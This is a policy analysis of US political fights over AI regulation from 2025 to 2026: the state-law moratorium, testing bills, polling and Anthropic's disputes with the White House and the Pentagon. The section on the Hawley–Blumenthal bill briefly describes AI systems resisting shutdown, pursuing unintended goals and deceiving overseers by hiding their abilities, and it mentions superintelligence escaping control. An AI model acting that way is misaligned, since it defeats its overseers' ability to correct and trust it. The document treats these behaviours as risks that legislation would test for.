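Adam Thierer, who had criticised Biden's order before Congress, first proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). House Republicans put it in section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The section would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Hung, 2026). The ban would have covered laws on testing dangerous models as well as laws on hiring software.

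The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Sullivan (2025) pointed out in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the ban was in a section on modernising federal computer systems. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was there.

Supporters' best argument for the ban was the cost of complying with many different state laws. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A start-up with customers across the country might have to follow all of them. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, in Fortune (2025). But the ban would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

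Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill. The Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly unrelated to the budget from such bills. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His 5 June version added $500 million for AI infrastructure to a programme that pays for broadband connections. States would have to pause their AI laws to qualify, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

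Senators then argued about how much money was at stake. Cruz's committee said that only states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million would have to pause their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. LawAI's legal analysis, *The AI moratorium*, found that a revised text could still affect the $42.45 billion already in the programme. Divided equally among fifty states, the new money came to $10 million each and the existing money to about $850 million. Far more states could have given up $10 million than $850 million to keep their AI laws.

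On 27 June, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, would allow the condition only on the new money. The text had to state this limit plainly, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

### The compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long worked on children's online safety, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. The compromise would still have barred states from placing certain burdens on AI, which the Center for Democracy & Technology warned would lead to a great deal of litigation (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

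Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. Woolf reported in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Bannon and others had contacted her office in outrage. She told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and added that the states had done so. She joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in proposing to remove the whole provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against the proposal.

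The margin exaggerates Republican opposition, because the 52 Republicans who voted to remove the proposal included Cruz, whose proposal it was. Once he knew it would fail, he and its other supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote in its favour. Andrews counted four Republican senators who had openly opposed it from the beginning, enough for a majority if all 47 Democrats voted with them.

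The vote was also a weak test of whether Republicans would defy Trump. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that Trump had never commented specifically on the ban, although Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Mike Davis, a conservative activist, told AP that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Senators could vote against David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had both campaigned for the ban, without openly voting against the president.

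### Why Republicans objected

Blackburn cared most about children, as did Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas. The Texas legislature had just passed a law to protect children from some uses of AI. It normally meets every two years, so Paxton feared that lawmakers would have to wait a long time to respond to a federal ban. She told Woolf that she wanted light regulation and room for innovation, but also "guardrails".

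On 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to the loss of state power and asked Congress to remove the provision. They praised the rest of the bill and supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but wanted to keep laws such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

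Bannon and Davis mainly distrusted large technology companies. House Judiciary staff had used conservatives' anger about social media censorship to argue against government influence over AI. Bannon's allies shared that anger but concluded that the companies themselves needed to be restrained. Thierer called this "animus surrounding Big Tech" the "differentiating factor" in the moratorium's defeat.

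Woolf describes a division between the tech right, including Musk, Andreessen and their ally Cruz, and nationalist populists such as Bannon and Greene. This division explains the anger on both sides, but the populists were not the only opponents of the ban. The House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Daniel Cochrane of Heritage said that everyone in the conservative movement wanted to beat China and simply had "different prescriptions for doing so".

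Most of these people were defending consumer protection, children and state power, and few were asking for tests of frontier models. Their opposition is good evidence that Republicans were divided over regulating AI, but much weaker evidence that they supported work on catastrophic risk. Greene came closer to that subject when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

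Josh Hawley had been among the first senators to attack the moratorium. On 29 September he and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which dealt directly with catastrophic risk. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's order. Grok 3 had already passed that threshold.

Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would test for "adverse AI incidents", including:

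- loss of control, such as a system that resists being shut down or pursues goals its designers did not intend;
- "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it, for example by hiding its abilities;
- use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition or labour markets.

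The bill's text does not require a model to meet safety criteria before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed badly. The bill was stricter than Biden's reporting duty but less strict than the licence that the two senators had proposed in 2023. However, the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. Officials would also prepare options, including "potential nationalization", for controlling superintelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control.

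Hawley's support is strong evidence that a Republican could back compulsory testing after Trump had revoked Biden's order. It is weaker evidence of his party's views, since he and Blumenthal were the bill's only original sponsors. The Senate sent the bill to the committee that Cruz chaired, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed no further action in June 2026.

### What the critics said instead of "AI safety"

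The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in Hawley's bill, though Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) promised a programme for "tracking AI safety concerns". He was evidently willing to use it, but the headline presented the bill as a way to put Americans first, and the text warned about "Big Tech". Other Republican critics also chose words that were familiar to conservatives, as these examples from the governors, AP and Woolf show:

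| Critic | Words | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Seventeen governors | "commonsense protections"; "laboratories of democracy" | State power and consumers |
| Mike Davis | "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists" | Corporate power |
| Angela Paxton | "we don't beta-test on our kids" | Children |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | "potentially dangerous"; "a violation of state rights" | Unknown abilities and state power |
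| Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast | "the most blasphemous endeavors" | Religion |

Republicans still used the word "safety". In their letter, the governors asked for "basic rules ensuring safety and fairness", three months after NIST had removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with research partners. They meant protecting the people of Arkansas or Utah, which a Republican could support without seeming to side with Biden.

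### Sacks and Anthropic

Anthropic had also opposed the moratorium. It later supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. In October 2025 the White House's AI advisers attacked the company in a dispute that began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by its co-founder (Clark, 2025).

Clark wrote that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and that he was "deeply afraid". He wanted the public to make companies release data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He did not mention either party. Sacks replied on 14 October, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

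Sriram Krishnan, who worked with Sacks at the White House, argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry about losing influence, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). When Hoffman, a major Democratic donor whose firm had invested in Anthropic, defended the company, Sacks called him the leading funder of "dirty tricks against President Trump". Sacks then accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

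The view that Anthropic was close to Democrats had some basis. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company had hired several former Biden officials, which annoyed Trump's AI staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord". Clark had written that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit fear.

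Amodei (2025) gave the company's formal answer on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wanted "policy over politics", said Anthropic had hired people from both parties, and listed its work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement. Its dispute with the Pentagon came later. He preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but said AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most major competitors.

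Amodei's best reply was that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for start-ups and other companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic, with revenue running at $7 billion a year, was not exempt. A company that wanted to use regulation against small competitors would be unlikely to support exempting them. Anthropic could still benefit from the law, because publishing safety protocols is easier for a developer that has already written them.

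The charge about "Woke AI" was weaker. SB 53 is about safety protocols, not a chatbot's opinions on race or sex. Anthropic had taken the same side on the moratorium as 17 Republican governors, and Amodei pointed to the Senate's 99–1 vote. Sacks and Krishnan attributed to Democrats a position that many Republicans had publicly defended four months earlier. Cruz had done something similar on the night of the vote, when he said "radical left-wing groups" would be pleased with the result.

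### The defence bill and the December order

Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. He sought to add a ban on state AI laws, and Trump now publicly backed the idea. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and claimed that some states were trying to "embed DEI ideology into AI models", according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). *States fight Trump's AI push* (2025) reported that Hawley, Greene and Sanders still objected.

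On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The bill's text, released five days later, left the measure out. This episode tested Republican independence better than the July vote had, because the critics were now opposing something the president had openly requested. But there was no recorded vote, and Democrats also opposed the measure, so it is unclear how many Republicans would have voted against the president.

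Trump then turned to an executive order, signed on 11 December. An order cannot repeal a state law, so he used lawsuits and federal money to put pressure on the states. The text in the Federal Register contains these main instructions:

1. Within 30 days, the Attorney General was to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. Within 90 days, the Commerce Secretary was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include any that made models "alter their truthful outputs" or forced companies to disclose information in breach of the Constitution.
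3. States with laws on that list would lose certain remaining broadband funds, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law on deception overrode state laws that altered a model's truthful answers.
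5. Trump's advisers would draft a law for Congress to replace conflicting state laws with a single national policy.

The broadband condition applied to money already in the programme, the same money the parliamentarian had protected in June. It covered only funds not intended for building networks, but it gave the administration leverage that Cruz had failed to get through Congress.

Trump justified the order partly by claiming that states were forcing "ideological bias" into models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. But the order could also weaken state rules on catastrophic risk. For example, a law requiring developers to publish safety protocols could be put on the Commerce Secretary's list if officials thought it compelled speech.

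The word "safety" appears in the order only in the phrase "child safety protections". Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on that subject, which answered one of Blackburn's main objections. But this exemption applied only to the law they were drafting, and he did not explicitly exempt child-safety laws from the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

Trump's order was still in force in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Executive Order on a National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*, but it had not stopped states from legislating. New York's governor signed an AI safety law in the same month as the order, though the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, reported that lobbying by Andreessen's firm, OpenAI and others had narrowed the law. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated in November 2026, still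 described a single federal law overriding state laws as a goal of the tech right.

The populists had meanwhile asked for federal oversight as well as the right to keep state laws. In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies urged Trump to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Hawley's bill had required testing but not approval. That same week, Trump backed out of signing an AI order after technology leaders objected, according to Fortune (2026). The version he signed on 2 June kept testing voluntary.

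## Whether voters and Congress divided by party

By December 2025, Republican voters had heard opposite messages about AI from their own side. Trump's advisers treated fear of AI as a left-wing cause, while Hawley, Bannon and 17 governors wanted more protection from AI. Polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that most Republicans still wanted AI to be safe, but that the parties increasingly disagreed about how fast it is advancing and whom to trust with it.

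### The starting point

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, before Biden's order.

Officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI and differed mainly over policy. Of all the officials, 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair", and 52% favoured audits of hiring software for bias. Democrats supported both measures more than Republicans did.

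### Safety

Voters do not seem to have come to hear "safety" as a Democratic word. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation when asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" If about 350 respondents belonged to each party, chance alone could produce a six-point gap, so this seven-point gap is barely distinguishable from none. The poll ran on 15 and 16 September 2026, just after Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

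That poll's sponsor is unnamed, but its results are consistent with a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026. In the Fox News poll, 80% wanted regulation to prioritize protecting the public, and 19% wanted it to promote innovation. Answers differed more by age than by party.

Few people will say they are against safety, so pollsters learn more when they ask about a trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if America lost its lead. Republicans were clearly less supportive than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it.

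Another survey, reported in *Poll* (2026), divided Trump's voters by whether they identified with his MAGA movement. Among those who did not, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI ahead of beating China, while MAGA voters were evenly split, 42% to 42%. The White House's message may therefore have had some effect on the voters most attached to Trump, although people who already liked his view of China would probably have answered this way even if they had heard nothing about AI safety.

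### Regulation

The parties differ much more over what the government should do. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,397 adults in which 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* covers a survey of 1,330 adults from the same period, in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little".

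| Answer | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (local officials) | Hatz and colleagues, 2023 | 84% | 68% | 16 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 59% | 52% | 7 |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 84% | 67% | 17 |
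| Government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 88% | 59% | 29 |

People asked whether the government is doing enough are also judging whoever runs it, so the two widest gaps may overstate polarization. The non-partisan Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, Pew's survey of 5,119 adults found that the Republican figure had fallen to 61% and the Democratic one had risen to 74%. Democrats still wanted regulation, so much of that change must reflect views of Biden and Trump.

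Democrats also became more suspicious of AI companies. The share with little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans. The presence of technology executives around Trump may explain these shifts, though Pew did not ask respondents for their reasons.

The partisan gap on regulation is also not clearly wider than it was before the White House turned against AI safety. It was 22 points in the Vanderbilt poll of September 2023, and 24 and 29 in the two polls of early 2026, but the questions differ too much for a few points to be meaningful. Republicans have long been more sceptical of regulation in general, and the difference between the parties seems smaller on AI. *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports an online poll of 2,257 likely voters, conducted that November for Demand Progress,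 a progressive advocacy group, which asked parallel questions about regulating AI and regulating business in general. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had the same main worry. On business in general, 65% of Democrats took one side and 61% of Republicans took the other.

### Bias

Republican politicians objected most to the civil-rights part of AI policy, so voters would be most likely to divide over it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans about reasons for adjusting what AI systems produce. Accuracy and safety had the most support, while reducing bias and promoting a better society had less. They had expected Republicans to accept adjustments for safety but resist those Republicans saw as ideological. Political ideology mattered more in America than in Germany for promoting a better society, the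 most openly political aim, but they found American attitudes fairly uniform overall.

This ranking resembles the answers of Republicans in the 2023 Ipsos poll and those of the local officials, more of whom favoured rules on safe AI than audits for bias. Ordinary people evidently separate the subjects that Biden's executive order combined.

### Experiments with the wording

Ordinary polls cannot separate the effect of a word from the effect of the policy it describes. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people pairs of proposals with randomly varied features and use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority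 to either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This effect was roughly four times as large as that of either other feature, and the effect in the United States was among the strongest. Preferences did not depend on whether respondents placed themselves on the left or the right.

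That last result combines all seven countries, including China and India, where "left" and "right" have little to do with Democrats and Republicans. Lundgren and Tallberg also did not attribute any proposal to a party or politician. Their experiment is good evidence that Americans like safety as a goal, but weaker evidence that they would still like it if it came from the other party.

In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had campaigned for the AI Safety Institute, sponsored a poll of 750 Republican voters. Pollsters told them that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced models for national security risks before release, and 77% supported it while 13% opposed it (ARI, *National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Republicans will evidently accept pre-release testing from Trump, but everyone heard the same question, so the result cannot show how many would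 have accepted it from Biden. To find out, pollsters would have to split respondents into random groups, as Gallup did with Obamacare, and describe the same testing rule to each group, crediting it to Trump, to Biden or to nobody.

### The Senate talks

In Congress, some Republicans who had fought Biden's order were discussing stricter rules by September 2026. Ted Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government stop a model's release and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

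A power to block models would go well beyond Biden's reporting requirement. Cruz had not necessarily changed his mind about regulation. He may have accepted safety rules in exchange for the preemption of state law, which was also in the draft and which he had failed to get through the Senate in 2025. Still, a Republican who believed that his party's voters despised AI safety would have been unlikely to offer that trade.

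Senators in the talks could not agree on how far the bill should go, Gold (2026) reported on 11 September in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Trump's opposition to regulation also made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

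Congress had also failed to pass a broad AI law in 2023, when few people considered the subject partisan, so the later failure is weak evidence that the parties had split over safety. Leading members of both parties said they wanted a bill, but the senators disagreed about its scope and had to consider a possible presidential veto.

The House also had a bipartisan proposal. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill to make CAISI permanent, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer of 2026 to impose safety and transparency requirements on developers. After the election, Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, called such requirements "table stakes" and said she was revising the bill. Her new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies and let the government pause a model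 when its developer had not done enough about catastrophic risk. Obernolte may not support those changes. If Democrats now write stronger bills than Republicans can accept, their success could open a party gap in Congress even without further attacks on AI safety from the White House.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's language on AI risk in September 2026 was harsher than Vance's had been in Paris. On the 14th he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, around the midterm elections, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

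His words changed more than his policy did. In June he had signed the order on voluntary testing, and his officials had delayed the release of new models. He had therefore accepted some guardrails in practice before he called the danger a hoax. He continued to reject compulsory ones after he said he did not mind them.

Trump had political reasons to soften his tone. In a late September survey of 2,140 people by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). According to *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and another 42% were unsure about it. Loyalty to Trump had apparently not led most Republicans to adopt his position on AI.

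### Campaign money and the midterms

Campaign spending on AI did not divide along party lines. Leading the Future, funded partly by Andreessen's firm, backed candidates who favoured light regulation. Public First, founded by two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, backed candidates who wanted safeguards.

In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Trahan concluded that "candidates who promised rules on AI won". She cited exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress. She also counted more than 40 local measures on data centres in ten states and said voters had chosen limits in all but one.

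The local results have little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities. Quinnipiac University had asked people who opposed a data centre in their community about three possible reasons. Electricity costs mattered to 72% of them, water use to 64% and noise to 41%. Someone can vote against a data centre for all three reasons without having any opinion on losing control of AI.

The exit polls do not settle the question either, because a voter who called AI a major factor could have chosen either party. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Trump was also unpopular for many other reasons, and 61% of likely voters disapproved of his performance in mid-September.

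Democrats had no clear lead on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, six weeks before the election, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about half of each party's supporters preferred their own side on the issue. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March, 33% considered both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). An issue on which voters barely distinguish the parties would be unlikely to produce a large Democratic victory.

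Transformer, a publication on AI policy, similarly judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well. The results are encouraging for the pro-safety side, but campaign groups choose which races to enter, and a group that backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful anyway.

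The election gave Democratic leaders control of the agenda in both houses from January 2027, though Trump can still veto what they pass. The candidates for the next presidential election may matter more for how voters see the issue. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, writes that the front-runners for 2028 have already taken clearly different positions. However, not all Republicans are leaving the language of safety to Democrats. Representative Nathaniel Moran titled his article for the same series "Republicans can help America win the AI race safely".

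### A gap that opened late

For several years Pew has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025, four months after Vance's speech in Paris, it asked 5,023 adults. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

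The parties reached this apparent consensus by moving in opposite directions. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The Republican share then fell by nine points and the Democratic share rose by five, leaving the two nearly equal. If both trends continued, Democrats would soon be the more concerned party.

Polls from 2026 suggest that voters divided by party, with Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans. In March, Quinnipiac University found 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans "very concerned" about AI. In May, 44% of Republicans but only 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, according to Axios (2026). By September, as Labow reports, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ, so the polls don't show an exact trend, but the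 partisan gap runs in the same direction in all three. Concern among the public as a whole changed little. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% more concerned than excited in June 2026, up two points from a year earlier.

Voters may have been following their leaders, as the research cited by Hatz and colleagues would predict. This fits the timing, since the gap appeared after politicians had begun to divide. But Republican concern may have started to fall while Biden was still president, and there are other explanations for the later difference. More Democrats than Republicans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs (78% to 61%), and Democrats care more about AI's effects on the environment. People of any party also tend to worry less about a powerful technology when they trust the president in charge of it.

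Opinion of Anthropic also offers little evidence that Republican voters adopted the White House's complaints about AI safety. The effect should have been strongest there, because Sacks had attacked the company. But in the company reputation survey that Axios published in May 2026, Anthropic ranked 15th among the most visible brands, with a one-point gap between the parties. Many respondents probably knew nothing of the dispute, which suggests that the administration's quarrels over AI safety had barely reached the public.

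Through 2025, AI safety was politically coded in Washington, but the public had not polarized over it. In 2026 the public became moderately polarized over the pace of AI, its effects and the government's handling of it. This division has not extended to the goal of safety. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

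## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

On 27 February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both restrictions would limit state power, so this is the clearest case in which officials labeled such limits partisan.

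The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but an appeals court has since rejected the company's claims in a parallel case. The facts below come from her order unless another source is named, and neither side disputed most of them.

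### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the agreement worth up to $200 million that Amodei later mentioned in his reply to Sacks. Until shortly before the sanctions, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

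Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what officials asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials said Anthropic would first have to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered similar wording in every contract for AI services, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

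Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress had created to keep hostile suppliers out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

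Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security. The second threat also went far beyond Biden's use of the same Act to demand information from developers.

### The words and the sanctions

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". In an essay the month before, he had called for a firm line against AI abuses within democracies and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

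Trump replied the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted a statement accusing Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling", "Silicon Valley ideology" and "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He promised the military a "more patriotic service", but did not use the words "left" or "woke" in the post.

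Neither man mentioned Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials. Members of the administration had complained in 2025 about these hires, who included Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, and Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser. The General Services Administration accused the company of bringing politics into the dispute, saying the agency stood with Trump "in rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security".

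In his post, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Defense One (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew whether the ban would become a legal designation or was a negotiating tactic. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

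Within about a week of the political announcement, the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and several other civilian agencies stopped using Claude, although the supply chain law that Hegseth cited gave him no power over them. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and worries. The company told the court that the full sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

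Anthropic called the designation "legally unsound" and said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. In an internal memo that the press published on 4 March, Amodei told employees that the department disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping to its limits. He too, then, attributed the dispute partly to party politics, though Lin found nothing to suggest that officials had seen the memo when they made their decision.

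### Who should set the limits?

The government's best argument is that elected authorities should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Amodei. If every supplier added its own rules, private contracts that few people read would determine how the country fights.

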